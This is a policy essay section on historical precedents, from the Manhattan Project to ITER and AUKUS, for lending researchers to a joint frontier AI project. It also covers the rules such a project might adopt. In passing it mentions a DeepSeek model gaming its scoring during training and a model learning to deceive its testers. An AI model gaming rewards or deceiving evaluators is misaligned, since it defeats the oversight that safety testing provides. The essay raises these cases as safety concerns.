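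Observers of the laboratory that those nine companies shared found that its researchers talked more frankly than people from competing companies usually do, and attributed this to the neutral site and the more basic research. Participants said their employers supported such projects because the work was risky and futuristic, and not something a company would want to do alone. In Grieco's terms, a company worries less about a partner's gain when that gain is many years from becoming a product. The delay is shorter in frontier AI, where a developer may need only about three months to put a new method into a model. The "common and basic" part of the work would therefore be valuable almost immediately, and a member that was ahead would have reason to worry about sharing it.

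### ICOT, the Fifth Generation institute

In 1982 MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to develop computers that could reason. Sakakibara lists nine participating companies, including all five from the VLSI project, and a planned laboratory of 40 scientists. Later in the decade ICOT had more than 100 researchers, lent by companies and national laboratories, and a budget of about $40 million a year. Its leaders described the work as "pre-pre-competitive", which put it even further from the companies' products than the VLSI research had been.

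ICOT is a clearer example of how a member can lose the researchers it sends. Evan Tick, an American computer scientist who had worked alongside ICOT's staff, wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that "not a few" of them had moved from one company to another or from a company to a university. Large Japanese companies expected people to stay for their whole careers, and Tick thought the moves surprised some employers. He saw them as part of a wider change in Japan, so the institute may not have caused them. Only a few years earlier, all the researchers on the VLSI project had returned to their employers.

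AI researchers today change employers often, which makes them much more like ICOT's staff than the VLSI project's. A small country that lent three of its ten best researchers and got one back would lose a fifth of its best people, and the one who returned would have to be very useful to make up for that loss.

Companies that got their staff back gained broader skills rather than a particular technique. Tick thought ICOT had trained a generation of engineers who were well educated in advanced computer science and would be better at managing their own groups. The engineers had also learned to work with universities, other companies and researchers abroad, which was unusual for company staff in Japan in the early 1980s. Tick did not put a value on these gains, which resemble what Zhou Guangzhao brought back from Dubna.

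### MCC and SEMATECH in the United States

American companies responded to the Japanese projects with consortia of their own. A group of computer and chip companies founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in 1982. The members were supposed to supply much of the research staff, but MCC's first head, the retired admiral Bobby Ray Inman, turned down many of the people they offered because he didn't think they were good enough, and hired much of his staff from outside instead.

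The formula predicts that a worried member will send somebody, but not its best, and MCC is the closest example. But fear of teaching competitors is only one possible reason. A manager who has to give up an engineer for several years will naturally offer one he can spare, even if no rivals are involved. Inman solved this problem by hiring from outside, but the people he hired had never worked for the members, so they had no post to return to and did not bring the results home.

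SEMATECH, which followed in 1987, brought together 14 American chip makers, and the federal government paid about half of its early budget. Many of its technical staff were assignees, whom the member companies lent for about two years and expected to return. SEMATECH set out to develop better manufacturing processes, but the members were reluctant to share the processes that gave them an advantage over each other. It soon put more of its effort into helping their equipment suppliers, from which every member could buy.

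This was a retreat to common benefits, like the VLSI project's choice of topics. But this time IBM was a member, and it was ahead of most of the others in manufacturing. It even gave SEMATECH the design of one of its advanced memory chips to use in developing processes. Grieco's formula suggests that a leader would refuse, but IBM also depended on American equipment makers that were losing ground to Japanese ones, so staying out would have had a downside.

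The leading country in AI might agree to take its allies' researchers if it depended on those allies for something it could not easily replace. The Netherlands or Japan, for example, could agree to cooperate on chip equipment only if its researchers were admitted. The leader would have no such reason to admit staff from a country whose help it did not need, and might well think they were coming only to learn.

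## How governments have limited foreign staff

In the early 1940s, Britain and the United States each led the other in atomic research for a time, and each resisted a full partnership while it was ahead.

### Britain and the United States, 1941 to 1958

In the summer of 1941 Britain had the better-organised project. A committee of British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible, and President Roosevelt later proposed a joint project. According to Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the British were unenthusiastic because they felt ahead in the science and misjudged what they could afford. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had warned him that whoever owned the first plant could dictate terms to everyone else. Cherwell wrote that, however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse" to putting himself completely at that neighbour's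 mercy.

Britain's lead lasted about a year. By the middle of 1942 it lacked the steel and skilled workers to build even a pilot plant, and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, described its early research as "a dwindling asset". Fakley reports that the British still had reservations about merging the two projects completely. When Anderson sent Washington written proposals for closer cooperation in August, the Americans put off a decision. Their project was passing to the Army, and they probably thought that Britain no longer had much to contribute.

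US Army security rules cut the exchange of atomic information with Britain to two subjects. In January 1943 James Conant, one of Roosevelt's science advisers, set out the underlying principle that the Americans would share only what Britain could use in the current war. This excluded most of what Britain wanted, because it could not build large plants before the war ended. Conant and his colleague Vannevar Bush also suspected that the British wanted the information for their post-war industry, partly because the head of the British project came from the chemical company ICI.

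Churchill complained to Roosevelt for months with little effect. His officials studied a wholly independent programme and concluded that it could not produce a bomb in time to influence the war. In July 1943 Bush and the American war secretary, Henry Stimson, met Churchill in London and cleared up some misunderstandings, and on 19 August Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement. They agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, and that each would need the other's consent to use it against a third country or tell a third country about it. Britain also answered the American suspicion by letting the American president decide what commercial advantage Britain could take from the work after the war.

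The agreement gave British staff access to only part of the project. Scientists in the two countries who worked on the same part of the research could exchange information fully, but information about building and running large plants could be shared only under special arrangements. British scientists' access therefore depended on where they worked. About 35 were fully integrated into Ernest Lawrence's team at Berkeley, and most stayed until the end of the war. Those who advised on another method of enriching uranium had all left by the autumn of 1944. At Los Alamos, the plutonium groups took no British staff.

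Cooperation depended heavily on a few people. Fakley attributes the better atmosphere after the Quebec Agreement almost entirely to personal relations, above all between General Groves and James Chadwick. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war, but Roosevelt told nobody in his government, and the agreement lapsed when he died.

Congress then passed a law that overrode the wartime arrangements. Senator Brien McMahon's bill for civilian control of atomic energy originally allowed some international exchange of scientific information. In February 1946, while Congress was considering it, the public learned that a Soviet spy network had been operating in Canada. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked at the Montreal Laboratory, went to prison for his part in the network. The bill's section "Dissemination of Information"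 became "Control of Information". The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed that August, allowed the death penalty for passing on restricted data, which included civilian information. The new congressional committee on atomic energy learned only afterwards that the United States had promised to obtain British consent before using the bomb.

A compromise in 1948 gave Britain access to some technical information again. In return, Britain gave up its right of consent over American use of atomic weapons and left the Americans more of the uranium supply. The arrest of Klaus Fuchs in February 1950 ended talks on wider cooperation. Full cooperation returned only in 1958, after the Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite made the Americans feel vulnerable.

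In 1943 the Americans feared that Britain would profit from what its scientists learned, but by 1950 they feared instead that Britain could not keep secrets from the Soviet Union. A leading member of a joint AI project might similarly be content for an ally's researchers to take knowledge home, but still send them away if the ally's security was poor.

### The French scientists in Montreal

France was not a party to the Quebec Agreement, but several French scientists worked at the Montreal Laboratory. Hans von Halban, its first director, had brought French research to Britain in 1940, and the British had promised the French certain patent rights in return. The Americans had not agreed to those promises.

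In July 1944 General de Gaulle, the head of the future French government, visited Ottawa, where three of the French scientists, Pierre Auger, Jules Guéron and Bertrand Goldschmidt, told him in a private conversation of a few minutes that the bomb was coming. In November, after Paris had been freed, the British let Halban go there to see Frédéric Joliot-Curie, his former chief and a Communist. Halban said they had discussed patents and that he had given away no secrets. Groves was furious because he believed Britain had broken its promise not to inform third countries. Halban had to stay in North America for about a year and could not work on the project.

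Holding Halban back did not change what de Gaulle already knew, and the Allies lost the work of an experienced physicist. Goldschmidt and Lew Kowarski went home in 1946 and helped France build a reactor and produce its first plutonium within three years. The quarrel also shows how a host can get into trouble by making separate promises to two partners. Before any researchers arrive, the members of a joint AI project would need to agree on what researchers may tell their governments when they leave, including researchers from countries that join late or are not members.

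### Three later exclusions

Turkey joined the American-led F-35 fighter programme in 2002, and its companies later made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts. It also bought an air-defence system from Russia, and the first deliveries arrived on 12 July 2019. Five days later the White House announced that Turkey was out of the programme, saying the F-35 could not coexist with a Russian system that would be used to learn about the aircraft's capabilities. Turkish pilots and mechanics training in the United States had to leave by the end of the month. American officials estimated that replacing the Turkish suppliers would cost $500 million to $600 million.

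As with Britain after the war, the fear was that knowledge would reach a third country. The United States could act on this fear because other suppliers could make the parts. In a joint AI project, expelling a member that supplied chip equipment would be much harder.

CERN's member states ended the laboratory's cooperation with Russia in protest at the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They did not renew the cooperation agreement, which expired on 30 November 2024, and about 500 researchers at Russian institutes lost their access. The decision had little to do with protecting knowledge, since CERN publishes its results. CERN also kept its agreement with the joint institute at Dubna, near Moscow, where Wang Ganchang had worked in the 1950s.

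The rule excluded people by employer, so a Russian physicist who worked for a German university could stay. A secondee is more exposed to this kind of exclusion than a permanent employee of any nationality, because her access depends on her home employer. A government that lends staff to a joint project risks having them all sent home partway through their work because of an unrelated dispute.

The United States restricts access to some of its national laboratories by citizenship. In the 2023 financial year, about 40,000 foreign citizens had access to the laboratories' sites, information or technology, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. A December 2024 law barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories, starting in April 2025, unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. Its supporters argued that visitors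 could take home sensitive knowledge. Of the three cases, this is the closest to the fear of returning secondees, but the law covers only weapons laboratories and is too recent for anyone to know whether it has slowed a rival.

### Travel and visas for AI researchers in late 2026

No government has had to decide whether to send people to a joint frontier AI laboratory, but China and the United States already restrict the movement of researchers.

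China mainly restricts people who want to leave. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Chinese universities and state companies already had similar rules for important staff, but extending them to private firms was new. Officials choose whom to restrict based on how important they think a person is to the country, not only on seniority or employer. The news came from unnamed sources, and it was unclear how many people the rules covered.

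Chinese officials became more worried when the American company Meta paid $2 billion for Manus, an AI company that had started in China and moved to Singapore. The government ordered Meta to undo the purchase and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China. Further rules took effect on 15 September. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) says they allow exit bans on people judged to endanger the country's industrial or technological security. *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026) says officials have also told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children need approval even for short trips.

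A government that requires approval for a holiday would probably examine a two-year secondment closely. But these measures also show that it could send people with less fear of losing them, because relatives at home give a secondee a strong reason to return. The drawback, as both newspapers point out, is that some engineers may leave earlier in their careers, before anyone thinks them important enough to restrict.

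China is generally behind the United States in frontier AI, yet it is the one restricting its best people's travel. This suggests that the country that is behind does not always want to exchange researchers. Chinese officials may think that the country would lose more from emigration than it would gain from what travellers learn, or that it leads in some parts of the field.

The United States mainly restricts entry. In May 2020 a presidential proclamation barred entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military, on the grounds that Beijing used some of them to acquire technology. In May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the government would aggressively revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields, but within weeks President Trump said Chinese students were welcome. That September Trump imposed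 a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, initially for a year. Its stated purpose was to protect American workers' jobs, but the fee would also raise the cost of hiring foreign AI researchers.

None of these measures was designed for AI laboratories, and American export law could affect a joint project more than they would. It treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States as an export to that person's country, so a laboratory may need a licence before a foreign colleague can see it. If the United States hosted a joint AI project and controlled its methods in this way, it would have to change the law or license the secondees. It could also refuse licences to some secondees without expelling their government from the project.

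Meanwhile, China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met that month, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two leaders also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

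On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as saying that nobody should have illusions about their differences. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the meeting mentioned this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

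It is uncertain whether the dialogue met again, as no public report appears to confirm that the next round took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said that the two sides had confirmed that round for 27 November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published three days before that date, still described the meeting as planned for November.

Even if it did, officials would have exchanged mainly explicit knowledge, such as written testing methods. Nobody has publicly proposed that the two countries lend each other staff. Their testers would have to work together to learn how the other side recognises a worrying result, and the countries' travel and visa rules now make that difficult.

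### When governments joined in order to learn

Some governments have accepted poor terms because they wanted their own people to learn, as Britain did in 1943. Chadwick mainly wanted to help the Americans finish, but Anderson had told Churchill in 1942 that, after a merger, Britain could resume the work from the point the joint effort had reached. Britain accepted limits on what its people could see, gave up its own wartime project and sent some of its best physicists. It expected them to return knowing more than they could have learned at home, and they did.

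Britain had few alternatives. It could not build the plants during the war, and Germany seemed a more urgent danger than an American lead. The United States had less reason to agree, and did so only after Churchill gave up control over the commercial benefits.

Australia has no nuclear power industry but is to acquire nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, the security agreement it announced with Britain and the United States in 2021. Australian sailors train at American nuclear schools and serve on partners' submarines, and Australian shipyard workers learn maintenance at Pearl Harbor. The explicit purpose is to bring skills home, since Australia has to show that it can run the submarines safely before it receives any. Its partners want this too, because an accident on an Australian submarine would harm their own programmes.

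AUKUS is closer to a secondment than almost any other current arrangement, but its members are not rivals. Australia has no competing submarine industry, and it has agreed to pay billions of dollars towards American and British shipbuilding. The earlier estimates suggest that a leading AI country might accept similar trainees from a small ally with few chips, because the ally could do little with what they learned except use the joint models well.

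China, the United States and Russia are rivals, but they are building the ITER fusion reactor in southern France together with the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. The members contribute mostly by making components, because each wants its own industry to learn. Six members made superconducting wire for the magnets, although fewer suppliers would have been simpler, and Europe and South Korea divided the nine sections of the reactor's main vessel. Learning at home was therefore part of the agreement, and the members did not have to rely on secondees for it.

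Letting each ITER member build parts of the fusion reactor at home was expensive. Sections of the vessel arrived with edges that did not match closely enough to weld, and repairs contributed to a new schedule in 2024 that delayed the start of research operations to 2034. The members also had little to fear from each other, because commercial fusion power was decades away when they signed the agreement in 2006. If an AI project let every member build part of its training system at home, the parts might also fit together badly, and the members could use what they had learned within months.

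### Rules for the joint laboratory

If members of a joint project still worried about what staff would take home, they could adopt rules to limit it. Such rules would also affect the members' shared safety work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, finding out why a model misbehaves and responding to accidents.

A joint project could hire permanent staff instead of taking secondees. Its staff would then have no planned return, and governments could not choose who comes, call them home early or tell them what to find out. Employees could still resign to join a programme at home, and there would be no secondment agreement showing the other members where they were going.

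Permanent staff would help safety work inside the project, where judgement takes years to develop, but would hurt safety work outside it. National bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, would have fewer people who had seen how a frontier model is made, and would know the project's systems mostly from documents.

CERN is only a partial precedent. Its staff of about 2,500 mainly run the machines and the laboratory, while more than 10,000 visiting scientists, who keep their jobs elsewhere, do most of the physics. A single employer can prevent pay disputes like the one at JET, a European fusion experiment near Oxford. The British staff there worked for their national atomic energy authority and earned much less than colleagues on European contracts. They sued, and in 1996 the court found the difference unjustified.

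Members could also divide the staff into groups and let people from rival countries work only on some subjects. This limits what each person can learn but, unlike a ban on secondees, still lets them take something home. Under the wartime rules at Los Alamos, the British went home weakest in the subject they had not been allowed to study. The restriction delayed them, but they still learned to make plutonium metal and tested a bomb about seven years after the war.

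Separating staff from parts of a project can make the work less safe, because people may not know why it is risky. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the wartime plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were storing uranium unsafely because nobody had told them what it was for. Los Alamos sent him to explain, and he insisted that the staff had to know how the danger arose to avoid it. An AI laboratory would face the same problem. DeepSeek learned from the training process that its model was earning points by exploiting the scoring, and a safety team without access to the training might have seen only the finished model. The members could exempt safety staff from the separation, but people who can see everything can also take the most knowledge home.

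### Black boxes

A black box is equipment or software that a partner may use but not inspect. The uranium enrichment consortium Urenco, whose technology A. Q. Khan took to Pakistan, now works partly in this way. A company that Urenco owns jointly with a French partner makes the centrifuges and supplies them to plants in France and the United States. The plants' operators run them without access to the technology inside, under restrictions set out in treaties between the governments. Under AUKUS, Australia will receive its submarines' reactors as sealed units that should never need refuelling, so its crews can learn to operate them without learning how to make the fuel.

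Urenco's black-box method works well when one partner makes a technology and another only uses it. In an AI project, members could use the joint models through a service without holding the weights, and researchers at home could run training software that they cannot read. But the method cannot keep the technology secret from secondees from rival countries if they help to build it. It therefore suits a project with a small core staff and many users better than one whose members share the research.

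Partners may dislike black boxes, which let them use a technology without examining how it works. In 2006 Britain threatened not to buy the F-35 unless the United States shared enough technology for Britain to operate the aircraft independently, and the two governments reached a compromise that December. A black box also slows a determined partner less than it may seem. Russia built enrichment plants in China whose machines the Chinese were not supposed to examine, and China later developed its own centrifuges. Outsiders do not know how much it learned from the Russian ones.

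These limits make safety harder to check, because members cannot inspect what they cannot open. Uranium enrichment offers a partial answer, since international inspectors do visit the plants. In the early 1980s, the countries that operated or were developing these plants agreed with the inspectors on short-notice visits to the sensitive halls, along routes that hid the most secret details. The inspectors only needed to know whether a plant was making what it had declared. Checking whether an AI model is safe is a much broader task, and testers may need to see how it was trained, so the same compromise would probably leave them less certain.

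### Waiting periods

A waiting period would stop a returning secondee from doing related work at home for a fixed time. Halban's year in North America was a crude version of this. Companies already use waiting periods. Google DeepMind reportedly paid some departing staff in Britain for up to a year on condition that they did not work for a competitor, though California does not enforce such agreements.

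The formula used earlier for months saved gives some idea of the effect. If know-how would reach the home programme anyway after L months, and the secondee cannot use it for the first w of them, she can beat the other routes by only L − w months. So

months saved = a × u × min(L − w, s × G)

and the saving is zero if w is as long as L. With the earlier values, a wait of six months would change the results as follows.

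| Diffusion lag (L) | Rival rich in computing power | Middling member | Member short of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, no wait | 6.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 12 months, six-month wait | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 7 months, no wait | 4.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 7 months, six-month wait | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 months, six-month wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If know-how spreads slowly, a wait mostly affects the strong rival, the member that others fear. If it spreads in seven months, a six-month wait removes most of the gain for the rival and the middling member, and about half of the third member's small gain. But the calculation treats all know-how alike. Judgement about large training runs might take years to arrive by other routes, so a six-month wait would hardly reduce its value.

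A waiting period depends on the secondee obeying it, and other governments could not easily check that she does. Six months at another desk would keep her from running experiments, but she could explain a short method to a colleague over lunch. The rule therefore works worst for knowledge that could be explained but has not been, because she can pass that on fastest. It would also keep experienced people away from safety work at home when their knowledge was freshest. Members could allow safety work during the wait, but the same techniques often make a model both safer and more capable, so the exception might become the usual way around the rule.

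### Equal briefing of all members

The project could tell every member everything that any of them learns, instead of limiting what secondees take home. A government would have less reason to fear a rival's secondee if its own researchers received the same briefing on the same day. Members would take home more knowledge in total, but the gap between them would narrow. ITER's members share on equal terms the information that the project generates, and CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results.

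Members would gain unequally even from the same briefing because, as in the earlier cases, a programme with many chips could use far more of it. A briefing also leaves out most tacit knowledge, so the secondee would still know more than people who had only read it. The project could reduce this difference by asking departing staff to give their final briefing to all the members, not only to their own government. Some would leave things out, as the British laser builders did, and nobody could prove it.

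This is the only one of the six rules that clearly helps safety work. Civil nuclear power is a good precedent. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, reactor operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which began work in 1989. Its members report incidents to one another and send teams of experienced staff from several countries to look for weaknesses in each other's plants. They accept foreign visitors because an accident anywhere damages all of them. But the visitors look at how a plant is run, and knowing how to run a reactor safely is little help in building a weapon. A rival might learn a good deal about training AI models from a report explaining why one learned to deceive its testers.

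### Closing home programmes

Under the most drastic rule, proposed in Forethought's plan, members would stop training frontier models outside the joint project, so returning staff would have nothing to apply their knowledge to. Countries that did not join could still be "in good standing" if they also stopped. They would receive cheap but restricted access to the models, the right to trade in AI products and a share of the equity. Other countries would be cut out of AI-related trade.

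Forethought supports this rule mainly because it thinks a single developer without close competitors could slow down, or pause for a few months, when progress became dangerously fast. This argument has little to do with secondees, but being able to slow down would benefit safety more than anything the other five rules could offer. The drawback is that a country without a home programme would slowly lose the people who can tell whether the joint project's safety claims are true, and would have no alternative if the project failed.

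History gives little reason to expect governments to keep such a promise when they do not trust the leader. In 1946 the United States proposed, in the Baruch Plan, that an international agency should control the dangerous parts of atomic energy, after which the Americans would scrap their own bombs. The Soviet Union refused. Britain stopped its wartime project in 1943, but by September 1945 it was planning to produce plutonium. The American law of August 1946 then removed Britain's main reason for relying on the United States. When ministers approved a British bomb in January 1947, the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, said that Britain could not "acquiesce in an American monopoly".

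The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has been more successful. Most countries have agreed not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in return for help with civil nuclear technology. The treaty has lasted partly because inspectors can look for large plants and nuclear material. They could also look for large data centres, but they would find much less evidence of a method that improves a small training run. The treaty also let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. Under Forethought's plan, the leading American companies would work for the joint project, so the United States would have to put its strongest programme into it before asking anyone else to stop.
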